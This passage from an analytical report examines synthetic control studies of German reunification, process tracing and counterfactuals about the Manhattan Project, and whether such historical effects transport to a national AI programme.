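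Adding Canada, Finland, Ireland and Sweden could still change the p-value, which depends on West Germany's rank. Finland and Sweden had severe financial crises in the early 1990s, and a crisis also makes a country diverge from its synthetic version. With all four added, there would be 21 countries. If West Germany still ranked first, the p-value would be 0.048. If two of the four had higher ratios than West Germany, it would be 0.14.

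### Results that changed with the order of the countries

Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018) made the first serious challenge in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, where they repeated the calculation on the original data with a different statistics program. The importance of income among the six characteristics came out at 84.5% instead of 44.2%, and at 71.0% when they listed the countries in the original order instead of alphabetically.

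Neither program was faulty. In the first step of the cross-validation, only five countries get positive weights, and six characteristics are available to explain them, so many sets of v's lead to exactly the same five weights. These sets predict income in the 1980s equally well, and which one a program returns depends on details like the order of the list. But they give different mixtures in the second step.

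The researchers searched billions of random sets of v's for equally good alternatives. The main result barely changed. Austria's share of the mixture varied only between 41.6% and 47.1%, and the equally good versions of synthetic West Germany differed by about $73 per person on average.

The robustness checks were much less stable. One is the *leave-one-out* test, which drops a country from the pool to see whether the result depends on it. When Klößner and colleagues dropped the United States, Austria's share could be anything from 0 to 67%, and equally good versions differed by about $1,200 a head on average. The 2015 article reported the version with the largest loss.

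They recommended going back to the original one-step method, which has only one solution. With all the countries included, this method confirmed the study, giving a loss of about 11% in 2003 and a ratio of 14.9, the highest of any country. Without the United States, the loss fell to about 8% and the ratio to 8.2, well below Norway's 12.7. West Germany then ranked second at best among the remaining 16 countries, so the p-value was at least 0.125.

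The United States matters so much because it grew quickly in the 1990s while much of Western Europe did not. Giving it a 22% weight amounts to assuming that West Germany would have shared in part of the American boom. The pre-1990 fit can't show whether the German economy would have done so.

### The 2025 replication

In *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, Francis (2025) raised three objections. One was that leaving countries that did badly in the 1990s out of the comparison pool might have exaggerated the harm from reunification.

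Another was a plain mistake. The article described its figures for income per head as 2002 dollars, but they were in current dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. Part of the rise from about $3,000 a head in 1960 to almost $30,000 in 2003 was therefore inflation. When Francis used the kind of series the article had described, West Germany's p-value stayed below 0.10, but several of the other checks gave weaker results.

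His last and most fundamental objection concerns the prices used to compare real incomes across countries. Statisticians have to value every country's output at the prices of some reference year, and the comparison depends on which year they pick, which economists call the *spatial Gerschenkron effect*. If Japan looks richer relative to Austria at 1995 prices than at 1965 prices, the best mixture of countries changes, and so does the counterfactual. Francis repeated the study with every reference year from 1960 to 2003, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10.

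With 17 countries, the two smallest possible p-values are 1/17 (0.059) and 2/17 (0.118), so a result below 0.10 means that West Germany had the highest ratio. If Francis kept the same 16 comparison countries, some other country had a ratio at least as high as West Germany's in 36 of his 44 versions.

The 44 versions use the same countries and years, so the 36 that go against the original finding and the 8 that support it are not separate pieces of evidence. Some reference years are also more sensible than others, and prices from 1960 are probably a poor guide to relative incomes in 1995. The result is still a problem for the study, because the method includes no rule for choosing the year.

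In an erratum published on 31 August 2025, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller thanked Francis and corrected the column of averages in the table above and the label, which they said came from an old draft. They said they knew of no real income series that covers West Germany and all the comparison countries on a consistent basis, so they divided every country's figures by the same American price index to remove inflation. They did this once before building the mixture and once after, and reported nearly identical results. They also wrote a separate reply, *Response to Francis (2025)*, in the same discussion-paper series as his critique.

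*Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025) contains the tables and charts. In the five-country mixture, only Japan's weight changes, from 0.16 to 0.15. West Germany still has the highest ratio of the 17 countries and Norway the second highest, so the p-value stays at 0.059.

The ratios themselves fell sharply after the correction, with the chart's scale running to about 4 in both corrected versions instead of about 15. Inflation probably explains most of the drop. In current dollars, a 3% mismatch in 1965 is a small amount because incomes were low in dollar terms, while a 12% gap in 2003 is a large one. Removing inflation makes the early mismatches bigger and the later gaps smaller. The synthetic version therefore fitted the early decades less closely than the original chart suggested, and West Germany stands out less than its old ratio implied.

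Mixtures of fewer countries also changed when the inflation adjustment came first. The three-country version went from 59% Austria, 26% United States and 15% Japan to roughly a third each, and Austria's share of the two-country version fell from 76% to 53%. The main mixture and the ranking were robust but these smaller mixtures were not, so a strategist who hears that a result is "robust" might ask which parts of it are.

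The corrected figures fix the label but not the problem with reference years. Dividing every country's 1985 income by the same number leaves Japan as rich relative to Austria as before, and Francis's point was that this relative position shifts with the reference year. The mislabelling also makes the 8% figure less reliable than the 12% one. The 12% figure compares two incomes in the same year, while the 8% figure divides losses in each year's dollars from 1990 to 2003 by an income in 1990 dollars. American prices rose by more than a quarter over that period, so the 8% figure is probably a little too high.

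A 2026 tutorial, *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, applied to the same question a newer technique that Titiunik developed with Matias Cattaneo and Yingjie Feng. Its mixture included Italy, which had no weight in the original, but it put the gap in 2003 at a similar 11%. The estimates of the loss agree fairly well, at roughly 7 to 12% in 2003, with the lower figures coming from versions without the United States. People still dispute whether a loss of that size is unusual enough, among 17 countries over 14 years, to attribute to reunification.

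### Whether Germany is a typical application

German reunification is a teaching example, and teaching examples are usually chosen because they work. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point about papers on methods, including his own, in *Springboards to overconfidence* (2023), a blog post about Abadie's 2021 guide to the method. This is selection on the outcome again, so the average synthetic control study may be less reliable than this one.

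The method gave less stable results in Philadelphia. *Debate over effect of reduced prosecutions on urban homicides* (2023), a summary by Andy Wheeler that Gelman published, describes a dispute over Larry Krasner, the city's progressive prosecutor. A study had used the method to attribute about 70 extra homicides a year to his policies. Critics then tried other reasonable choices of data and model, and quite a few of these suggested that his policies had reduced homicides, though often with too much uncertainty to rule out no effect. The critics' choices changed the sign of the estimate, whereas other choices in the German case changed only its size and p-value.

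When there is no effect, researchers who can choose which earlier years and characteristics to match may still find a "significant" one far more often than the stated 5% of the time. Software can also produce misleading results. Xu (2026), in *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*, acknowledged that a package for a related method had used an undocumented routine until December 2025. For one of the package's estimators, the routine could make the reported range of uncertainty much too narrow.

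The method is popular despite these limitations. Abadie (2021) notes that government agencies, think tanks and consulting firms have adopted it, and that it was prominent in the official evaluation of a large Gates Foundation programme on teaching.

### What a case must have

The German study had 30 years of data from before the treatment, 16 comparison countries and a treatment with an exact date. After ten years of scrutiny, economists still disagree about whether its main result is statistically unusual. The cases that AI strategists usually cite have no comparable run of earlier data and no pool of comparison countries. Before using the method on a historical case, an analyst would need:

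- **A treatment with a clear date**, which people did not start reacting to years earlier.
- **An outcome measured repeatedly**, in the same way and for many years before the treatment, in the treated case and in every comparison case.
- **A pool of untreated cases**, at least 19 if the analyst wants a p-value of 0.05, and none of them with a large upheaval of its own.
- **A treated case inside the range of the pool.** An average cannot be higher than its highest member.
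- **Little spillover** from the treated case to the others.
- **An effect larger than the ordinary ups and downs** of the outcome, and enough years afterwards for it to appear.

The Manhattan Project fails on the second of these. Its outcome is the date of the first bomb, a single event, so there is no earlier series for a mixture of other countries to match. Apollo has the same problem, and its only obvious comparison case, the Soviet programme, was also a crash programme. East Germany does have yearly income figures, but those compared in the previous section start in 1950, five years after Soviet control began.

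An estimate of how some policy affected the American lead in AI would run into the Swiss problem, because the United States is ahead of every other country and no weighted average of the others can reproduce its record. The method suits narrower questions better. If one American state passed a strict AI law, an analyst could compare data-centre construction there with a weighted average of other states, fitted to monthly figures from before the law. If companies responded by building in neighbouring states instead, that would distort the comparison, so the analyst would have to leave those states out of the pool.

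## Testing a story that has no comparison case: the Manhattan Project

No average of other countries can substitute for the United States of 1942, so people who credit the Manhattan Project with an effect have to defend the claim some other way. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that analysts have only two options when experiments are impossible. They can collect more real cases, some with the supposed cause and some without it, or they can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have happened.

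Fearon explained the problem with a single case in terms of *degrees of freedom*, the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. One case and one explanation give 1 − 1 − 1, or −1. With negative degrees of freedom, the case cannot support a causal claim on its own. Anyone who explains a single event without mentioning other cases is therefore relying on an imaginary case, which Fearon asks them to describe.

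### Changing as little of the past as possible

It is easy to imagine a past that suits one's argument. The Roman historian Livy claimed that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome, and some scholars think he was really attacking the idea that great men make history. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls such stories "counterfactuals of convenience" and proposes rules to prevent them:

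- Start from a small change that could easily have happened, such as an assassin missing.
- Predict only the near future, using generalisations that already have evidence behind them.
- Ask whether people in the altered story would have reacted in ways that put events back on their original course.
- Compare the story with rival stories about the same change.

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a 1996 book on counterfactual thought experiments, call a story that starts from a small change to history a "minimal rewrite."

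Fearon prefers small changes, such as a different single decision, to changes in large forces such as nationalism, because he expects that the surrounding facts could more often have stayed the same. He calls a change that meets this condition *cotenable* with those facts. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, for example, had argued that in 1914 European leaders wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage, and that without this belief the July crisis would have remained a minor quarrel between Austria and Serbia. Scott Sagan replied that the rest of 1914 could not have stayed the same without the belief, because armies with purely defensive plans could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, and this might also have led to war.

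By this standard, "If there had been no Second World War" is a poor counterfactual for judging the Manhattan Project. It also removes the war budget, the secrecy and the German threat, so nobody could tell which of them mattered. "If President Roosevelt had turned the proposal down in October 1941" is much better, because it leaves the war, the physics and the scientists unchanged.

### From fission to the Soviet bomb

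In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission, and he published the result almost at once. Splitting an atom also releases neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that only two people had thought of such a reaction in the previous six years, but that three physicists or teams thought of it independently within about a week of hearing about fission.

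One of the original two was the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, who thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933, while he was finding jobs for German colleagues who had lost theirs under the Nazis. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war and saw at once that a chain reaction might make a bomb. In 1936 he gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but gave way when Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted him. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

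Szilárd then helped to get Albert Einstein's warning to Roosevelt. The government set up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, but little happened. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. An earlier published estimate was in tons. The British government then set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs received a copy and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the report, and Lawrence lobbied for action in Washington.

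| Year | United States | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Einstein's letter in August, small committee in October | Secret project from the spring | Official research programme |
| 1940 | Physicists work out in May that plutonium could fuel a bomb | Physicists reach the same idea in July | |
| 1941 | Roosevelt approves a full effort on 9 October | | German invasion pushes the research down the list. A spy sends a summary of the MAUD report in September |
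| 1942 | General Groves takes charge in September. First chain reaction in December | A test reactor gives off more neutrons than it takes in, in April. The leadership decides against a full programme in June | Spies report that the US, Britain and Germany are all working on a bomb |
| 1943 | Large factories under construction | Reactor experiments continue | Research restarts with about 50 people |
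| 1944 | Workforce peaks in June at about 125,000 | | The head of the project reviews about 3,000 pages of stolen documents |
| 1945 | Trinity test on 16 July, Hiroshima on 6 August | Surrender in May, still without a chain reaction | Full programme after Hiroshima |
| 1949 | | | First test on 29 August |

Germany's leaders turned down a full programme because a bomb would have come too late to affect the war, and Speer's arms factories needed the materials and workers. The Allies did not know this. They spied surprisingly little on the German project until after the Normandy landings in June 1944, when an American mission followed the armies to look for evidence of it. In November the mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was not close to building a bomb. That autumn Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb,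 heard from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and he became the only scientist to resign.

### Four tests for evidence inside one case

Process tracing uses evidence from inside the case, such as dates, orders and letters. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) describes four tests adapted from Andrew Bennett, who built on Van Evera's work. He illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

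The stable dog did not bark that night, which suggests that it knew whoever came for the horse. This clue is a *straw in the wind*, because it makes Straker a little more suspicious but settles nothing. A stranger called Simpson had been lurking near the stable. But someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that evening. The theory that Simpson was the killer must pass this *hoop test*, and it fails. Straker had a surgical knife on him. If the knife was unusual enough, it is a *smoking gun* for the theory that he meant to injure the horse, though the theory could be true even if nobody had found a knife. Holmes concludes that the horse killed Straker with a kick. No single clue proves this, but together the clues are *doubly decisive*, because they rule out the other suspects and point to the horse.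 A single piece of evidence is rarely this strong in social science.

| Test | How likely is the evidence if the story is true? | And if it is false? | Finding the evidence | Not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Fairly likely | Slightly less likely | Helps a little | Hurts a little |
| Hoop | Almost certain | Fairly likely | Helps a little | Nearly rules the story out |
| Smoking gun | Possible | Very unlikely | Nearly proves it | Hurts a little |
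| Doubly decisive | Almost certain | Very unlikely | Nearly proves it | Nearly rules it out |

These categories have no sharp boundaries, and in a 2019 note Collier recommends newer work that treats the tests as matters of degree. He cites papers by Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who use Bayesian probability to update their confidence in a story as evidence comes in. Under this approach, evidence that fits a story can still count against it if the evidence fits a rival story better.

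### Did fear of a German bomb cause the programme?

The full claim would be that fear of a German bomb, rather than indifference to German research, led Roosevelt to approve a full US programme by October 1941. If so, somebody must have feared a German bomb before then and told the government. Einstein's letter shows that somebody did, so the claim passes this hoop test. But the letter would also exist if Roosevelt had acted for some other reason, so passing the test supports the claim only a little.

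The timing is more informative, because it shows that fear alone did not cause the programme. Roosevelt heard the warning in 1939 and approved a full effort two years later. From October 1939 to late 1942 the government spent about $15 million on the bomb, less than 1% of the eventual total. If fear had been enough, the money should have come sooner, and certainly after Germany conquered France in June 1940.

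The evidence that a bomb could work changed in 1941. The MAUD report optimistically put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. American engineers refused to give any estimate, so the physicist Arthur Compton suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and none of them objected.

The report and fear can both help explain the outcome, so evidence for one does not count against the other. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) explains that the political scientist Sherry Zaks distinguishes explanations that exclude each other from *coincident* ones, which both contribute to the outcome. Confirming one coincident explanation does not test the other. Fear and feasibility were more closely connected than coincident explanations need to be, because Frisch and Peierls did their calculation partly out of fear that Germany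 was doing the same.

According to Fearon, anyone who wants to say which of two causes mattered more needs at least two imaginary cases, one with only the first cause and one with only the second. The period from August 1939 to mid-1941 comes close to one of them. The US government had been warned about Germany but had no convincing evidence that a bomb would work, and it did very little. No real period comes close to the other case, in which the government has a convincing report but no fear of Germany. Roosevelt might have approved the programme even without that fear, since his country was preparing for war and Britain was already working on a bomb.

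The scientists' own accounts support the claim about them. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Frisch explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that German physicists had very probably had it too. But Einstein was speaking after Hiroshima, when he had good reason to regret the letter, and neither man made the decision in Washington.

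Fear of Germany does not explain why the programme continued into the summer of 1945. By the end of 1944 the Americans had evidence that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work continued at full speed and the Trinity test took place ten weeks later. By then officials had other reasons to continue, including avoiding an invasion of Japan and gaining a stronger position against the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, told Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

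The evidence rules out fear as the only cause of the programme and as the reason for finishing it. It does not show whether the government would have approved a full effort in 1941 without that fear.

### Was there a race?

Whether there was a race depends on the dates and on which countries one means. If a race requires two countries to run full programmes at the same time, each trying to finish first, then the claim that the United States and Germany were in one fails a hoop test. The German leadership decided against a full programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the American one.

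Before June 1942 Germany and the United States were much closer. German officials had started earlier and backed the research more firmly, and in April 1942, three months before the Americans, their physicists measured a net gain of neutrons in a reactor. Anyone in Washington who thought in 1941 that Germany was competing was right. Ord argues that better intelligence before 1942 would probably have made the Americans go faster, because it would have revealed an active German project. The race was imaginary only later, between the summer of 1942 and the end of 1944.

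Allied behaviour in those years is strong evidence of what the Allies believed, but almost no evidence of whether Germany was racing to build a bomb. Commandos and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied the German project with heavy water, which slows neutrons down in a reactor. In 1943 some leading American physicists feared that Germany would use radioactive material to poison food supplies, and themselves began working out which substances would make the best poison. The Allies didn't know whether Germany was building a bomb, so they would have done all this either way.

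A harder question is whether Germany could have built a bomb in time. In a minimal rewrite of history, the physicist Werner Heisenberg uses the April result to ask Speer for a much larger programme. Heisenberg said after the war that the result could have justified one. Germany could have afforded it, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

But several other things would have had to change for Germany to have a bomb by May 1945. German physicists had wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, which left them dependent on the Norwegian heavy water. They arranged the uranium in layers and did not try the much better lattice of separate lumps until February 1945. They also seem never to have considered a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would have worked. A larger staff might have caught some of these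 mistakes.

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Levy reports that thinking through alternative outcomes partly corrects this *hindsight bias*. The bias is a reason not to dismiss the German threat too quickly, and Ord thinks the threat was serious even with hindsight. The evidence rules out a German programme close to success in 1945, but it doesn't show what Germany would have done if it had learned how large the American programme was. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own programme, in which case American secrecy may have prevented a real race.

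The Soviet Union was the country actually following the United States. Its leaders knew of the American project by early 1942, but they spent little on their own project until Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

### How many years did the programme save?

If the US government had done no more than continue its 1941 research contracts, there would almost certainly have been no American bomb during the war. The scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the total cost. Most of the money went on making the explosive material, with 60% of the budget spent on the uranium plants and related works at Oak Ridge and 20% on the plutonium plant at Hanford. Better research in university laboratories could not plausibly have replaced these factories.

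There is also good evidence that the managers were paying for speed. They did not know which method of separating uranium-235 would work best, so they built two plants using different methods, each costing about a quarter of the whole budget. They developed a plutonium bomb at the same time, and the Army used one bomb of each kind within three days. A government that wanted the cheapest bomb would have picked one method and waited to see if it worked. This is close to a smoking gun for the claim that the programme traded money for time, but it does not show how much time this saved.

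The best evidence for testing the Manhattan Project story comes from other countries. There was only one first bomb, but five countries had built a bomb by 1964. The tests are easy to date, but the decisions to build are harder. French governments, for example, avoided an open commitment until 1958.

| Country | Decision to build | First test | Time taken | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
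| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Spies, captured German uranium |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | Published American research |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | Soviet technical aid until about 1960 |

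The four later programmes took about six years on average. The American programme was the fastest, although its builders were the only ones who did not know that a bomb was possible. The table can't show how often such programmes succeed, because it selects on the outcome. It leaves out countries such as Sweden and Libya, which started work towards a bomb and gave up.

If the United States had kept to small contracts during the war and begun a full programme in September 1945, then at its wartime speed it would have tested a bomb between July 1948 and June 1949, depending on whether the wartime programme is dated from Groves's appointment or Roosevelt's approval. At the speed of the British programme, it would have done so in June 1951. On these assumptions, the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by three to six years.

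The Soviet programme provides a rough check. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without stolen secrets its first test might have come in 1950 or 1951. Without a bomb at Hiroshima, its leaders would also have lacked proof that the effort was worthwhile, and the test would probably have come later still.

Some people who warn against racing have suggested that the bomb could have been delayed by a decade. They point out that it might then have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when a treaty to control it would have been easier to reach. This would have required the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all to wait until about 1950 to start. That could have happened, since an American government might have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. But the story depends on three governments holding back and on a prediction about diplomacy a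 decade later, which breaks Levy's rules about small changes and short forecasts.

Roosevelt's imagined refusal in October 1941 has the opposite problem, because it might have changed too little. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later, and the same scientists would surely have asked again. The programme would have been absent for the whole war only if he had kept refusing.

*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* also suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. The three-to-six-year estimate is compatible with this, since all three governments might have finished within a few years of one another if they had started in 1945 or 1946. The programme may therefore have affected whether any country had a monopoly on the bomb, as well as when it arrived. Evidence from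 inside the American project cannot settle that, because it depends on what British and Soviet leaders would have done.

### Counting the cases

Ord calls the atomic bomb "something of a natural experiment", because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to build one during the Second World War. In this report's terms, it is a weak quasi-experiment. The governments that spent heavily were not selected by anything like chance, and the five projects were not independent. Britain merged its project into the American one in 1943, and the Soviet Union copied from both.

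Several confounders also helped decide who could run a crash programme and who would finish. The American government had war powers and a military budget so large that the whole project cost about nine days of it. It had uranium, which the Soviet Union and Japan lacked, and no enemy was bombing or invading its territory. It had refugee scientists, whereas Germany had lost half of the nuclear physicists cited there before 1933. It also had British help, which General Groves once called "helpful but not vital", though he wrote elsewhere that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

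That makes at least five differences between the powers: money, uranium, safety from attack, scientists and help from an ally. By Fearon's formula, five cases and five explanations give 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, the same as one case with one explanation. The four powers that failed during the war therefore can't show that a crash programme made the difference.

All five powers had the same published physics and fixed goal, so neither can explain why only one succeeded, though they may well explain why anyone could succeed by 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

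Smaller questions have more usable cases. Ord judged the difficulty of each step towards a bomb partly by how many of the programmes got stuck on it:

- **Measuring graphite.** The British and German teams both got this wrong, although it was not especially hard. The Americans corrected the British, and nobody corrected the Germans.
- **Arranging the uranium in a reactor.** Szilárd thought of the lattice in July 1939. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures until spies told them in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and then they found the lattice almost at once.
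- **Using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb.** The Americans overlooked this for two years, until the British told them.

Five programmes are still few, but the causes of their mistakes can be identified and the corrections dated. In each example, a team made an early assumption and did not recheck it until an outsider intervened, and in the German case no outsider ever did. This finding is much better supported than any general rule about crash programmes, but also much narrower.

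The claim that being first gives a country a lasting lead can be checked against three weapons. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the fission bomb and one year behind on both the fusion bomb and intercontinental missiles. But the Soviet test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the fusion gap grows to three years if one counts only the first true Soviet fusion bomb, in 1955. The Soviet Union was fifteen months ahead on missiles if one counts the first successful flight.

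## Deciding whether a historical effect would carry over to AI

Suppose historians agreed that the Manhattan Project brought the first atomic bomb forward by exactly four years, which is within the three-to-six-year range that the evidence supports. Someone who wants a national AI programme would still have to explain why it would bring AI forward by four years, or at all. An exact figure for the 1940s doesn't show how the effect would have differed if the goal had been vaguer or a rich private industry had already been doing the work.

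### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may carry an effect from the population they studied to a different one. The two computer scientists call this *transportability*. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate how a treatment works at each age. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is

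> P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means that someone imposes the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. P denotes probabilities in Los Angeles and P* those in New York. The formula gives the result in the new setting by averaging the results at each level of the condition that matters, weighted by how common each level is in that setting. To get the effect, researchers apply the formula with and without the treatment and take the difference.

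Suppose a drug cures an extra 10 in every 100 people under 50 and an extra 30 in every 100 older people. If 60% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the drug cures an extra 18 per 100 there. If 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, it cures an extra 22 per 100 in New York. Demographers have reweighted averages like this for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution was to ask what justifies it.

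The formula is right only if the treatment works the same way at each age in both cities. That assumption is more plausible for age than for many other things researchers might record. Suppose that instead of age they had recorded how well people speak the local language, which rises with age but has no influence on the treatment, and found that New Yorkers speak it better. They would have to adjust the Los Angeles result if New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers are the same age and learned the language sooner. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so researchers need to know why the cities differ to choose the right formula.

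Many conditions in historical cases, like language skill, may only stand in for what matters. Government funding of the atomic bomb may have mattered in itself, or only because a government at war doesn't care about price or can order scientists and steel to go where it wants. If the second is true, a publicly funded AI programme in peacetime would lack the condition that produced the effect.

### One case, one level

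The formula requires a result at every level of every condition, and a single case supplies only one level of each. The Manhattan Project had a fixed end point, a government that paid for everything, a product that was very expensive to copy, and no public release. If each of these four conditions has just two levels, there are 16 combinations, and the project covers one. Apollo covers the same one, since NASA also had a fixed goal and a government customer, and its Moon rocket could not be bought or cheaply copied. Kuiken's two successes are therefore no more informative than one would be about how crash programmes do in the other 15 combinations.

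A future AI programme is also a single case, so the weights in the formula become an analyst's probabilities that each condition will hold. Take only the fixed end point, and suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI programme would have one as definite as the bomb's. The expected time saved is

> 0.3 × 4 years + 0.7 × e

where e is the time a crash programme saves without a definite end point. History gives no value for e in this case. If it could be anything from a year lost, because the programme disrupted companies that were already doing the work, to four years saved, the answer is somewhere between half a year and four years. At a 90% chance of a definite end point the range would shrink to between three and a half years and four. Perfect knowledge of 1945 is therefore worth a lot when the conditions match and very little when they don't.

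### Four conditions of a crash programme

The people who built the atomic bomb knew what would count as finishing. Martin and Halina observed in 2019 that there is no agreed way to recognise AGI, and that researchers who study animal minds still argue about what general intelligence is and how to test for it. They accept that narrower aims, such as beating the best human at one task, have a clear finish, but a comparison with the bomb project then covers only the programme pursuing that aim. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on an index that combines many tests, but no score on it would mean the work is finished.

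Martin and Halina also thought crash funding would be much riskier in AI than in nuclear physics because nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. That difference now looks less important, because companies can evidently make fast progress without a settled theory of intelligence. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 159 for its GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. However, this progress doesn't settle when a government should declare success.

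The Manhattan Project differs most from current AI development in who pays and who builds. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI. Even so, Martin and Halina put the whole cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in modern money, and the four companies spent that much about every two weeks in the third quarter. In 2019 Martin and Halina could fairly say that no AI project had anything like Manhattan-scale funding, but AI spending now exceeds the Manhattan Project's.

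The Manhattan Project multiplied the US government's spending on the bomb more than a hundredfold. If Congress gave an AI programme the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project had in its peak year, about $120 billion, it would add roughly a sixth to what four companies already plan to invest. Lack of money was the main obstacle in 1942, but it isn't now. A government might still speed up AI development by pooling the chips and researchers of rival companies, but the Manhattan Project can't show how much pooling alone would help, because it also greatly increased funding.

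A privately financed technology also depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. According to an article in Fortune (2026), spending in the American railway boom peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. Railway companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by issuing bonds, and many went bankrupt when revenue fell. Railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Big technology companies have mostly paid for AI out of profits, but that may be changing. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, as Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The railways may be a better guide than the bomb to whether AI spending will last, although they are also a single case.

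Copying is much easier in AI than it was with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with excellent spies, because a stolen design was useless without factories to make the explosive. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, its *weights*, that anyone who gets it can run without repeating the training. Rivals without the file can also catch up quickly on their own. Since 2023, Epoch AI finds, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

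How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks and estimates the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. The gap was wider still in a British and American study of hacking ability, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Still, all the estimates in months are much shorter than the four-year lead the United States had with the atomic bomb.

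The last condition matters here because all these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. The Army kept the two kinds of bomb it built, whereas AI companies sell access to their models or give the weights away. Gibbons points out that a company head who releases a model does no direct harm, and that the damage comes later, when people misuse it at scale. She quotes two experts who argue in *Foreign Affairs* that there is no comparable example of public release for nuclear weapons.

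A national programme might keep its models secret, so the formula shouldn't use today's rate of public release. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss this problem for conditions that the treatment itself changes, such as cholesterol in a trial of a heart drug. The correct weight is P*(z | do(x)), how common each level would be once the treatment is in place, instead of P*(z), how common it is beforehand. For a secret AI programme, that means little or no public release and probably a longer lag, because rivals would have less to learn from. The programme would also give up sales, which help to pay for data centres.

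Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos would still leak its main ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. He used this to argue against leaving safety research until just before anyone builds very powerful AI, because the leader would have little time to spare. His conclusion assumes that AI secrets leak about as fast as nuclear ones did, which is itself a claim that a historical effect carries over to AI. However, model weights kept on a computer network would probably be harder to protect than a uranium factory.

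### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Nuclear history may still be useful to people who work on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and sorts them into four problem areas.

The reviewed works disagree about secrecy in the early years of a new technology. Katja Grace found that Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. Most of the works treat the failed Baruch Plan as a warning. A group led by Benjamin Boudreaux concludes that rivals won't regard an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technical lead.

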